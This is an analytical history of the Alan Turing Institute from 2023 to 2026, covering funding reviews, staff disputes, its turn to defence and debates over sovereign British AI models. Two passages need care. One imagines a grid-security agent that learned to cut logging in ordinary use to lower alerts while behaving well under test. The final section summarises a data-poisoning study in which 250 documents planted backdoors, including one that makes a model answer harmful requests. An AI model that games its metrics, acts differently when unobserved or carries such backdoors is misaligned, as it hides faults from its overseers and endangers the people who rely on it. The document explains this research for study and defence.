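EPSRC reviewed the Turing from May to December 2023 to decide whether to keep funding it, while the research councils were choosing programmes on responsible AI. Ian Hogarth built the taskforce in almost exactly the same months. After the review, the Turing was given £100 million over five years, which the Chancellor announced in March 2024, and a list of problems to fix. In October 2024 the institute began a redundancy consultation that affected about a third of its staff, and in December 93 employees declared that they had no confidence in its executives.

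### Three tests for a grand challenge

The Alan Turing Institute had decided to focus on fewer subjects before the 2024 review. In its March 2023 strategy, Turing 2.0, it chose three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. Its leaders reasoned that other countries could spend far more, so they would only take on subjects that met three criteria. The subject had to involve a serious social or economic problem, AI had to be capable of transforming the field, and Britain had to have a lasting advantage in it. Health qualified partly because British researchers could access large sets of patient records.

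The safety of advanced AI was not one of the three challenges, though it might have met the tests for selection. The possible harm was serious, and Britain had Google DeepMind in London and more than a decade of research at Oxford. AI safety fitted less easily with the test about transforming a field, which was about AI as a remedy rather than a problem. But the Turing's leaders did not apply that test strictly, because they justified the defence challenge by the risks AI creates in cyber warfare as well as by its uses.

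The strategy mentioned mass extinction, but as a result of climate change, land use and pollution. It came closest to frontier safety in its plans for cyber defence. A new research centre would study agents that learn by trial and error, like the programs that had beaten champions at video games, and test whether such agents could defend a computer network or find weaknesses in ordinary software. AISI later tested language models for similar abilities.

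The leaders admitted that they might have chosen the wrong subjects and promised to watch for new ones. Their examples of new subjects were quantum computing, financial services and manufacturing, although ChatGPT had been released four months earlier. They thought the research councils were better placed to decide how to fund most fundamental research. The councils had no programme on frontier AI either, so neither the institute nor its funders had taken responsibility for it.

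Much of what the Turing did under the new strategy was useful. According to its annual report for 2023–24, it set up a £26 million research cluster for digital twins. It also worked with the Met Office on an AI weather model that forecast temperature, humidity and pressure about as accurately as the Met Office's own global model.

### The reviewers and their witnesses

Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the review panel. Of the six other external members, one each came from Oxford Brookes University, the London School of Economics, the Department for Transport and the industry group UK Quantum, and two came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* called them independent experts. They were independent of the Turing's partner universities but less so of its defence customers, since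 the laboratory was paying for one of the institute's research centres. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC advised the panel and then wrote EPSRC's response to its findings.

The panel read the Turing's documents and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of whom held a position at the institute. The company witnesses came from Accenture, Roche, Microsoft and NATS, and none came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The only witness listed as representing the taskforce was Yarin Gal, its research director.

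EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found "clear value" in the institute's work. The review panel praised an AI system that had controlled a section of airspace in trials with NATS, the policy research of CETaS, and a laboratory that answered the government's statistical questions about COVID-19. It thought the work of the last two would have been hard to do elsewhere. Some foreign and industrial partners called the Turing a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. The institute's research software engineers also impressed the panel.

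The Turing gave the panel a list of its five proudest achievements, including David Leslie's ethics guidance, which it said a dozen government departments had put into practice. That would be wider use than other evidence shows, but the review does not name the departments, and the Turing was making a case for its own funding.

### A veto for every trustee

The panel had concerns in five areas: governance, carrying out the strategy, relations with the rest of the field, financial management and operations. It treated governance as the most urgent.

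The agreement that set up the Turing involved the trustees in operational decisions and gave each of them a veto. If the chief executive wanted to close a programme at one founding university and spend the money on a stronger group in Belfast, for example, that university's trustee could block the decision, as could any other trustee who feared their own university would be next. The panel heard that decisions had been slow and difficult. It also found the arrangement hard to justify because the founding universities no longer contributed core funding.

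Five universities could veto the Turing's plans, which helps explain why others did not see the institute as theirs. This power would also have made it hard for the Turing to bring competing universities together. Several academics told the panel that the institute competed with them for grants and contracts, and some thought a single university could have done its research.

UKRI's auditors examined the same arrangements and were less critical, finding "a good governance system" that needed some improvements. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) was therefore harsher than the auditors' findings justified, although the panel did want fundamental change.

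The financial findings were worse. Staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that the hours it charged to some UKRI projects were the hours people had worked. The panel struggled to tell how the Turing had spent its core grant and received no financial plan for the next five years. The auditors did not accuse anyone of misusing money. EPSRC was partly at fault, because it had recently funded the institute one year at a time, which made long-term planning risky, and had approved some of the accounting methods the auditors criticised.

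The panel liked the strategy's three challenges but could not tell which existing projects the Turing would stop to pursue them. It doubted that staff understood the plan as clearly as Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive, and Doug Gurr, the chair, did.

Some departments trusted the Turing's advice, but officials from others suggested to the panel that the institute could not always work in the way or at the pace they needed. The panel thought ministers and funders had to decide whether advising the government was one of the institute's main jobs, which would require more money and a different kind of staff. The officials' comments support the view that ministers wanted speed when they built the taskforce elsewhere in 2023, though the panel did not discuss the taskforce and the officials may have had other work in mind.

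The panel supported further funding on four conditions: a new constitution, more detail on the strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a financial plan. It recommended at least £15 million a year, the amount the Turing had received in each of the previous two years. The £100 million award came to a third more per year.

### One mention of AISI

The panel did not discuss language models or frontier AI in its report of more than 40 pages. It named AISI once, in a list of organisations whose relationship with the Turing was unsettled. It suggested the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Responsible AI UK and techUK as partners for work on responsible AI, but not AISI.

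AISI was only seven weeks old when the panel finished, so its absence from the second list is understandable. The panel's omission of language models is harder to excuse. EPSRC had asked the panel to assess the Turing's leadership in AI and its influence on the government's priorities. A month into the review, Tony Blair and William Hague accused the institute of failing at both, largely because of language models. The panel could have rejected the charge, but it did not address it.

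The most likely explanation is that the panel judged the Turing against the institute's own strategy. It checked whether the Turing had a good plan for its three challenges, so it could easily miss a subject that the strategy left out. This is a normal way to assess an institute, but it meant that EPSRC spent seven months reviewing the national institute for AI during the year of ChatGPT without asking in public whether it should study the most capable models. EPSRC had the remit and an obvious opportunity to ask, and it gave no reason for leaving the subject out. This counts as ignoring frontier safety, though there is no sign that anyone at EPSRC opposed work on it.

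### Four appointments and a letter

In March 2024, Turing staff complained that the institute had appointed four male academics as directors for health, the environment, defence and national security, and fundamental research. More than 180 people signed a letter to Innes and two other executives, according to Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity*.

The letter's signatories wrote that they did not mean to belittle the new directors and looked forward to working with them. They asked what the institute did to attract applicants from under-represented groups and how many women had been on the shortlists. By their count, the leadership had 13 men and six women, while women made up 47 per cent of the workforce.

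Four people chosen at random from a group with the same mix of men and women as the Turing's workforce would all be men about one time in 13. The candidates for senior AI posts probably included a higher proportion of men, which would make the result less surprising. The question about shortlists was therefore a good one, because a lack of women on them would mean the problem lay in recruitment, whereas if there were many, the institute would have had to explain its final choices.

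Innes replied that the Turing made its appointments "through free and fair competition and on the basis of merit". She acknowledged that diverse leadership mattered and offered to discuss what else the institute could do, but her published reply gave no figures for the shortlists. EPSRC's panel had advised the Turing to make its senior leadership more diverse, in the report it completed three months before the letter.

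### A third of the staff at risk

In the annual report published in September 2024, Gurr called the period "a time of renewal". The following month the Turing began consulting staff about redundancies. Around 140 of its 440 employees were at risk, though people included in such a consultation do not necessarily lose their jobs.

The Turing planned redundancies a few months after winning £100 million, but the award did not make it rich. It added only about £5 million a year to the previous core grant, and the institute's total income was £45 million in the year to March 2024, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. In 2024–25, the year of the consultation, the institute's accounts show income of £49.0 million and spending of £58.1 million. Charities often spend project money in a later year than they receive it, so the institute may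 have planned part of that gap.

The strategy also made cuts likely. The Turing had promised to do "fewer things", and EPSRC's panel had told it to list the activities it would stop or change. The panel did not ask for redundancies, but closing projects was likely to put jobs at risk.

In December, 93 employees, about a fifth of the staff, wrote to the trustees to say they had no confidence in the executive team and to ask the board to intervene. According to BusinessCloud, they complained about governance, transparency, diversity, the institute's direction and the redundancies. They warned that the cuts put the Turing's reputation at risk, and said that trust had collapsed and that stress and burnout were growing. An internal review reportedly reached similar conclusions.

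Later reports sometimes confused the two letters. In August 2025 Personnel Today wrote that about 180 staff had declared no confidence in the leadership, nearly twice the true number. The larger group had signed the other letter, in which they asked about diversity and did not call for anyone to leave.

The trustees did not remove Innes that winter. In spring 2025 she defended the changes as a necessary response to advances in AI, and the Turing planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects, according to a press report quoted by Slashdot. It was still considering job cuts six months after the consultation began. By that summer, when Peter Kyle demanded that the institute shift towards defence and staff complained to the Charity Commission, it had told about 50 people their jobs were at risk. The number of the original 140 who left does not seem to have been published.

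Chalmers, writing in UnHerd in August 2025, dismissed the latest protests as the work of people whose projects the institute had cut. He thought that giving in to them would take the Turing further from what the government wanted and might drive away its defence specialists. People at risk of redundancy have a reason to criticise their managers, but this cannot explain the March 2024 letter, which came seven months before the redundancy consultation. It also does not show that the December signatories were wrong about the institute's direction. EPSRC's panel, whose members' jobs were not at stake, had found the strategy unclear a year earlier.

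### Whether safety came into it

Staff wanted fairer appointments, more openness, a clearer direction and secure jobs. The published accounts of the two letters do not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of control or any other risk from frontier AI. There is no evidence that those who complained about direction wanted the Turing to work on frontier models, though some may have.

The effect of the cuts on ethics and safety work is harder to judge, because the institute does not seem to have published a breakdown of the jobs at risk by team. The public policy programme, which produced Leslie's guide, was still active after the consultation began. The institute's *Public policy impacts* page reported in February 2025 on children's hopes for better AI education, ahead of a summit in Paris. It also reported that the Council of Europe had adopted a Turing method for assessing how AI systems affect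 human rights. Neither item shows how many people still worked in the programme, and both could have come from work that staff finished before leaving.

The dispute probably made the Turing less attractive to researchers who wanted to study frontier AI. Those looking for a job in late 2024, when the institute was considering cutting a third of its posts, could instead apply to AISI, which had a promise of funding until the end of the decade and access to unreleased models. Those advantages would probably have been enough to draw them to AISI even at the same salary.

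The clearest loss was in online safety, which Chalmers listed among the areas where the Turing had cut projects by August 2025. Kyle did not think the institute should be doing this work. It was relevant to frontier AI because some of the Turing's online safety researchers had gone on to test chatbots. They knew how to write hundreds of awkward or malicious requests, put them to a model and measure its responses, which was a large part of what AISI was hiring people to do.

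## The turn to defence and national resilience, 2025–2026

In April 2025 Mark Girolami, the Turing's chief scientist, announced that it would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects. In July Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, to say that he wanted defence and national security at the core of its remaining work. Over the next sixteen months the institute changed its chief executive, chair and main purpose. By autumn 2026 its leaders were arguing that Britain needed its own AI models. Critics had attacked the Turing in 2023 for failing to build such models.

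### Kyle's terms

According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, Kyle told Gurr that improving Britain's AI capabilities was "critical" to national security. He suggested a new leadership team to match the institute's "renewed purpose". Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as saying that its work outside defence "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus and strengthen sovereign capability.

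Kyle wrote that the Turing should keep receiving the money it needed for its reforms. But further investment would depend on whether it delivered his vision, and he said its longer-term funding might be reviewed in 2026. Civil Society reported that he also expected the reforms to make the institute less dependent on government money from 2026–27.

It is hard to see how the institute could both do more defence research and depend less on the government. Defence and security work already brought in about 29 per cent of the Turing's income in 2024–25, and the main customers for such research are ministries and intelligence agencies. If the Turing replaced a research grant with a Ministry of Defence contract, it would depend less on EPSRC but just as much on public money. Kyle may have hoped that defence companies would provide more of the funding.

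The government had recently promised its NATO allies to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, with up to 1.5 per cent going on wider security. When reporters asked whether money for the Turing would count towards the target, the prime minister's office did not rule this out, replying that the 1.5 per cent would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society". Kyle probably wrote his letter because ministers agreed with their own defence review, which had called greater use of autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the armed forces. Counting the Turing's funding would have done little to meet the target, since its core grant is less than one two-thousandth of the roughly £45 billion a year intended for wider security.

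Gurr and Jean Innes, the chief executive, accepted Kyle's terms. In a reply reported by The Stack, they promised to step up work on defence, national security and sovereign capability, and called this a duty at a time of national need. They also promised research that "cannot or would not be undertaken by industry or individual universities", wording almost identical to Computer Weekly's summary of Kyle's request. Their reply is therefore weak evidence of what they would have chosen with secure funding. The institute had worked with GCHQ since it opened and had made defence one of its three challenges in 2023, so the main change Kyle wanted was to rank defence above the other two.

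### Seventy-eight projects

By the autumn, 78 projects had closed, moved elsewhere or finished. Computer Weekly attributed this to Kyle's letter, but Kyle did not write until July, and Girolami's announcement in April had already implied that 82 projects would stop or leave. A press report that spring had put the planned closures at almost a quarter of 101 projects, but the final total is far closer to Girolami's figure.

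Kyle may have influenced which projects survived, or made managers move faster. He probably didn't cause most of the closures, which the Turing had already planned.

The total would also count a health project that became a company the same as one that managers stopped halfway. This makes it a poor measure of how much research the country lost, though it fairly reflects how much narrower the institute became.

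The Turing planned to replace the old projects with a mission to develop tools for defending energy, transport and other critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It also wanted closer partnerships with the security services on AI security, protective sensing and the assessment of strategic threats. The trustees asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise them by November on how the institute could best support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence.

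The Turing kept some of its civilian work. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the institute still intended to step up its research on health and the environment. In January 2026 the government announced that Meta was giving $1 million through the institute for fellowships that would put AI experts into public services. One transport project was to analyse images and videos to help councils decide which repairs to do first. Girolami, by then acting chief executive, told Computer Weekly that AI could strengthen "the UK's resilience and prosperity". The term "resilience" could cover civilian projects like this as well as defence, which was increasingly useful to an institute that wanted to keep some of its civilian research.

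Accepting money from an American technology company is slightly at odds with a commitment to sovereign capability, but Meta's gift was worth less than a twentieth of the Turing's annual core grant and gave the company no power to switch anything off.

### Who investigated the complaint

In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission about the Turing's governance and, according to Chalmers, alleged a "toxic internal culture". The institute said that the commission had not notified it of a complaint, and that an independent investigation prompted by an earlier complaint to UKRI had found no concerns.

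UKRI, however, told Civil Society that it had not investigated the earlier complaint itself, because the Turing was an independent legal entity, and had passed it to the charity's own whistleblowing team. The investigation could still have been independent if that team hired an outside investigator. In an October interview with the BBC, Gurr repeated that it had been independent but did not name the investigator. Staff who distrusted the institute's leaders had little reason to trust an unnamed investigator whom those leaders had presumably chosen.

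UKRI's caution is also odd because EPSRC had made the Turing change its constitution as a condition of its grant. Yet UKRI thought it could not look into an allegation about how the people spending that grant behaved, because the Turing was an independent charity.

Innes announced on 4 September that she would step down. She said her work on the new strategy was nearly complete and that it was "the right time for new leadership". Kyle had called for new leaders two months earlier, and 93 employees had declared no confidence in the executives the previous December. The Charity Commission had also opened a compliance case by then. Any of these could have persuaded her or the trustees. Kyle soon moved to another department, but his policy for the Turing remained in place.

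In March 2026 the commission gave the trustees formal regulatory advice and closed the case. It did not open a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation, which would have allowed it to suspend or remove trustees. Neither side could fairly claim to have won, because the commission evidently found something to improve but probably did not believe the charity was falling apart.

Published accounts of the dispute do not connect it to frontier AI, but it took up the leaders' time while AISI was collecting more than 800 applications for its alignment fund.

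### A plan for UKRI

In February 2026 the trustees made the kind of appointment Kyle had wanted, choosing George Williamson as chief executive, to start in May. Williamson was then head of His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which builds technology for the intelligence agencies.

Gurr left at the beginning of April to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and Vanessa Lawrence, previously co-deputy chair, became interim chair. A few days later, over the Easter weekend, UKRI published its midterm review, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. The Turing also had an acting chief executive when it received the review, its worst official verdict.

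The reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI published their five main recommendations:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a more open way of setting priorities
- the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny
- better relations with the institute's main stakeholders, including places for them on the board
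- a framework for judging value for money, agreed with EPSRC

The request for the "return" of scientific advice implies that the Turing had given it up at some point. It was strange for the institute to lack such advice while deciding which research to close.

The advice about the board could also undo part of a reform made in 2024, when the Turing changed its constitution after EPSRC's panel objected to the trustees' vetoes. UKRI did not name the stakeholders who should now be represented. If they include defence departments, the government will have a direct voice on the board, which the charity's rules have never reserved for it. This might speed up decisions, but it would also make it harder for the trustees to refuse a minister.

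UKRI did not mention language models, frontier AI or AISI when it announced the review's results. AISI had barely opened when EPSRC's panel finished its work, but by Easter 2026 it was more than two years old and had more funding than the Turing's core programme. A review of the national AI institute's purpose was an obvious occasion to explain where the Turing's work should end and AISI's should begin.

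UKRI asked Williamson for a plan, with measures of success, by September 2026, and promised to have it independently assessed. On 30 November Times Higher Education reported that an academic review had found the institute "on the right trajectory". The reviewers had also found progress on value for money, which is a lower mark than "satisfactory". This was very probably the promised assessment, because it came two months after the deadline and covered value for money. If so, the Turing delivered its plan, but the reviewers could judge Williamson's intentions much better than his results so soon after the deadline.

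### The case for British models

In June 2026 the American government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. British companies that had started to build products on one of them lost access overnight. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* called this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". The university has an interest in the argument, since it hosts the Isambard-AI supercomputer and would gain from more public spending on British computing.

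Williamson made the same case in October. He said defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare had come to rely on AI. He argued that Britain should not depend solely on systems that it could not inspect or control, or that someone abroad could restrict or switch off. Stan reported Williamson's view that "political and commercial pressures" might cut off access when the country needed it.

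Williamson thought the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups rather than compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose budgets it could not match. Its main focus would be "national resilience", from protecting critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. The disinformation work is close to the online safety research the institute had recently cut, but Williamson could now justify it as a defence against hostile states.

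Later that month he gained support from the Council for Science and Technology, whose 2013 letter had led to the Turing's creation. The council wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), the council wanted one person in government to lead on sovereignty. It advised ministers to keep access to the best foreign systems and also explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services.

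CETaS, the Turing's national security policy centre, followed with a roadmap on 18 November. It proposed a medium-sized British model, with a first build in late 2027. The model would be open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run its trained parameters. The roadmap also recommended having two suppliers and testing fallbacks in advance.

That first build would come seven years after GPT-3 and would bring the institute close to the publicly funded open models that Martin Goodson proposed in 2023.

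The CETaS model may not be the first of its kind. Cosine, a British company, is building one called Lumen Sovereign with partners that include BT, HSBC and the Turing. Mitchell (2026), in *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model*, reported that Cosine would train it entirely on Isambard-AI, with computing time from the government, and that customers would run it on their own machines. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI* reported that Cosine planned to build the model from scratch and hoped customers could use it by the end of 2026. If Cosine succeeds, being British will not be enough to justify a publicly funded model, though such a model could still be worth having if it is open to researchers who cannot afford Cosine's product.

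Computing power will limit any British model in 2027. The government announced a £750 million national supercomputer in June, as part of a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but the machine is not due to start operating until 2030. CETaS's first build would have to share Isambard-AI, or a similar machine, with other researchers.

The June block is also a stronger argument for the recommendation about suppliers than for a new British model. A British company that had been using Anthropic's model could have switched to another American developer's, if it had prepared to. For example, a company might have two American suppliers, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being cut off during the year. If the two cutoffs are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 in 400. But a single order from the American government could cut off both, in which case the chance might be close to 1 in 20. A British model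 is therefore most useful against a general ban on foreign customers, a more drastic step than the American government took in June.

### Blair's think tank wants a different laboratory

In March, before the block, the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) had argued that a sovereign equivalent of ChatGPT would be a mistake, because Britain could not afford to compete with America and China at the frontier. The paper instead proposed that the government create a national open-source AI laboratory by expanding i.AI, its in-house team that builds AI tools for public services.

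The laboratory's staff would mostly adapt open models that others had trained. They would fine-tune these models on British data for particular jobs, or "distil" them by training smaller models to imitate them. They would also write tests and safety tools that departments could share, and help maintain the open-source software that AI developers everywhere depend on. Ideally, the laboratory would report to the AI minister or to the chief AI officer in Downing Street.

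Williamson also rejected copying ChatGPT, so the two sides disagree less than the title of the think tank's paper suggests. They differ mainly over whether Britain needs to train a model from scratch.

If the NHS wanted a model to summarise hospital discharge letters, the laboratory in the think tank's plan would download an open model, train it further on examples of good summaries and install it on NHS computers. No foreign government could then switch it off, because the NHS would have its own copy. This would remove most of the danger Williamson described, for a small fraction of the cost of training a new model.

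It would not remove all of it. The original developer might stop publishing new versions, leaving the NHS with a model that slowly went out of date. British staff would also know little about the original training data, which someone could have used to plant a backdoor of the kind David Leslie described in 2019. A team that trained its own model could choose and check the data, but the model might be worse. For most public services, the cheaper approach looks like better value. A British-trained model makes most sense in defence and intelligence, where officials may need to know exactly what went into it.

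The think tank's economic evidence is weaker than its engineering argument. It estimated that open-source software was worth £46.5 billion to the British economy in 2020, but that was two years before ChatGPT, and the software was mostly ordinary software rather than AI. The figure is of very little use for estimating what a laboratory for adapting AI models would earn.

The Tony Blair Institute's plan did not mention the Turing. It was the second time in three years that people close to Blair had designed a national AI laboratory and left the Turing out. Sentinel, the laboratory that Blair and William Hague proposed in 2023, was meant to stop dangerous models leaking, whereas the new one would publish its work for anyone to use. But its staff would start with models that were already public, and the think tank credited AISI with having made Britain a leader in AI safety, so the change was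 smaller than it seems.

### One control room, three problems

"Security" has become almost as ambiguous as "safety". When Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, he told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name reflected serious risks with security implications. His examples were all things people might use AI for: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). Five months later he wanted the Turing to work on security too, by which he mostly meant helping the state defend itself.

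In a speech reprinted in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the technology secretary described AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence and increasing resilience in strategically important areas, while still buying the best foreign technology. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* defines it more broadly, as a nation's capacity to "develop, control, and govern" AI according to its own priorities.

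The word "control" causes confusion because people use it in two senses. People who want sovereign AI usually mean that nobody abroad can take the system away. A country could have that kind of control and still lack the kind that frontier safety researchers mean, which is that those running the system can make it do what they intend.

Suppose a company that runs part of the electricity grid uses an AI agent to watch for intruders. The agent reads activity logs from hundreds of control-room computers. It raises an alert when something looks wrong and can disconnect a machine that an intruder has taken over. The company rents the underlying model from an American developer.

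One Friday in January, the American government orders the developer to stop serving foreign customers. The agent stops working that evening, and four tired engineers have to read the logs themselves. Any hostile state that follows the news can tell that an attack that weekend is more likely to succeed.

The CETaS proposals would help a great deal here. If the company had a British open-weight model on its own computers, and had practised switching to it, the agent could be working again within the hour. Even if that model were slightly less capable, the company would be much better off than with no model.

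Now suppose the agent has a fault unrelated to America. In training, its developers rewarded it for keeping unresolved alerts low, and it learned that reducing logging on the busiest computers produces fewer alerts. It leaves the logging alone in tests, when examiners plant a fake intruder and check every log, but reduces it in ordinary use, and the managers see an encouraging fall in alerts.

Moving to the British model would not fix this if its developers had trained it with the same reward, which would still favour hiding alerts wherever the model ran. The company could inspect the model's parameters, but these are billions of numbers with no labels to show which ones produce this behaviour. The engineers would need a way to find out whether the agent behaved differently when its inputs suggested that nobody was checking. Frontier safety researchers face this problem with models from any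 country.

A second supplier would not necessarily help either. If both developers used similar training methods, both agents might reduce the logging. The company needs a fallback under its own or another country's control to protect against a foreign ban, but to protect against misalignment it needs one that works differently, such as simpler software or engineers who still know how to read the logs.

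Open weights could even make dangerous faults harder to fix. A developer that finds one in a model it hosts can withdraw or repair the model for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, each user has to install the repair, and a criminal who wants to exploit the fault will not install it. Anthropic protested in June that it had seen no evidence of a serious flaw in its model, which suggests that American officials had claimed there was one. If they had been right, the block might have protected British customers as well as inconveniencing them.

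Owning a model still has advantages for safety. British researchers could test it as often as they liked, compare versions from different stages of its training, and train a copy to misbehave to see whether they could detect the misbehaviour. But their results might not apply to much stronger systems.

Rehearsing a fallback also helps, because a company that cannot run the grid without its agent will be reluctant to switch the agent off when it starts behaving oddly. Practising without the agent every month makes it easier for the company to act on its suspicions.

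A writer for techUK, the technology trade body, argued that a customer that cannot work out for itself how a model fails has to rely on the seller, and "that is not sovereignty". On this view, Britain's ability to test models is as much a sovereign capability as its ability to build them, and AISI may have done more for sovereignty than a medium-sized British model would. The government could act on this view cheaply by setting aside part of any national model's budget to pay people to look for its faults.

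### Was defence the right choice?

Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir in Britain, welcomed Kyle's letter. He told the BBC that the country was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries" and needed to put everything it could into staying ahead. Palantir supplies data software to the British armed forces, so more military spending on AI is good for its business. But there were independent grounds for much of his case. Parliament's Defence Committee had identified a gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI and what it had delivered, and the ministry was unlikely to close that gap without outside experts.

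The institute was also well placed for defence work because it already ran research centres on defence AI and cyber defence, and its staff were used to working with people who keep secrets. An ordinary university department would find secret work difficult, because academics need to publish and many of their students come from abroad. Choosing one subject would also address a complaint reviewers had made since 2023, that it was unclear what the institute would stop doing.

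This argument became a little weaker in 2026, when the Ministry of Defence set up a Defence Universities Alliance to "reorientate academia" towards defence and national security. Almost 100 universities applied, and the ministry chose 35, including Oxford and Edinburgh, two of the Turing's founders. If these universities are going to do defence research together, the Turing will have to show what it adds. It could coordinate their work on AI if they stopped seeing it as a competitor.

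Critics of defence research worry most about independence. RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?* argued that the alliance had to protect intellectual independence, openness and critical inquiry, and that universities should be able to pursue knowledge beyond the state's strategic priorities. RUSI's warning is more persuasive because it is a defence think tank and is unlikely to object to defence research as such. The worry applies more strongly to the Turing, which depends on the government for most of its income, than to a university, which has students, endowments and dozens of other departments.

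If a Turing researcher discovered that a system the army was about to buy picked out the wrong targets in fog, she could probably tell the army, which would have every reason to listen. But she might not be able to publish the finding, in which case other researchers could not check it, and neither Parliament nor a rival supplier would learn of the fault. This arrangement works well when the customer wants to hear the truth, which is less likely once it has announced the purchase.

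This is the opposite of the openness Leslie had urged on civilian departments. The army can't be expected to publish the weaknesses of its weapons, but a narrower institute will probably also have fewer people whose job is to question how the government uses AI on its own citizens. UKRI's reviewers wanted outside scientific scrutiny restored, but that would help only if the people doing it had clearance to see the work.

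Changing course so often also does harm. The institute chose three challenges in March 2023, received Kyle's instructions in July 2025, and was told in April 2026 to adopt a single mission. A doctorate takes about four years, so a student who joined the Turing in 2023 to work on health could have seen its priorities change twice before finishing. Researchers working on problems that take many years, as alignment may well do, have good reason to prefer an employer with steadier plans. Williamson might help most by keeping the same plan until 2030.

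On balance, defence was a reasonable choice for an institute that had to choose a focus, though Kyle made it with little public discussion of what the country would lose in health and environmental research. The choice could help or hinder work on frontier safety. An institute run by a former head of HMGCC, with cleared staff and secure buildings, is better placed to do secret tests on weapons and cyberattacks than the Turing was in 2023. But a mission to protect Britain from its enemies gives researchers no particular reason to study whether Britain's own AI systems will follow instructions.

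## Research with the AI Security Institute and on frontier risk

In October 2025, while the Turing was winding up most of its old projects, six of its researchers published a study with colleagues at Anthropic and AISI. They trained 72 language models to find out how many malicious documents it takes to corrupt one. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls the study the largest of data poisoning to date. The study is also the best evidence that the Turing contributes to frontier AI safety.

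### Two hundred and fifty documents

Data poisoning means slipping text into a model's training data to change its behaviour. Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, the kind of hidden fault David Leslie warned civil servants about in 2019. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

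In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned or only on their number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random and ran each version of the experiment three times.

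The researchers chose a fairly harmless backdoor. The model was supposed to write gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

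The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The table compares this result with what an attacker would have needed if the share had mattered:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
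| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents that worked in the study | 250 | 250 |

The number may not be exactly constant. The true minimum could be between 100 and 250 documents, so one model might need up to two and a half times as many as another. But the largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest, so it would have required nearly 22 times as many documents if attackers needed a fixed share of the training text.

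This makes Leslie's remedy of filtering the training data harder to carry out. The largest model was trained on text equivalent to about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would raise about 155,000 false alarms, when only 250 documents were poisoned.

Souly and colleagues also gave Pythia, an open model, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. They then tested fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model into a useful assistant, by giving a Llama model a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Using a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to whether this worked. An assistant that helps criminals is much more worrying than one that produces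 nonsense, but an attacker would have to tamper with a company's fine-tuning data, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge important limits to the study. Its largest model was small by the standards of 2025, and Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards than to make it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product, because they did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. Previous studies of this were inconclusive. In the new experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

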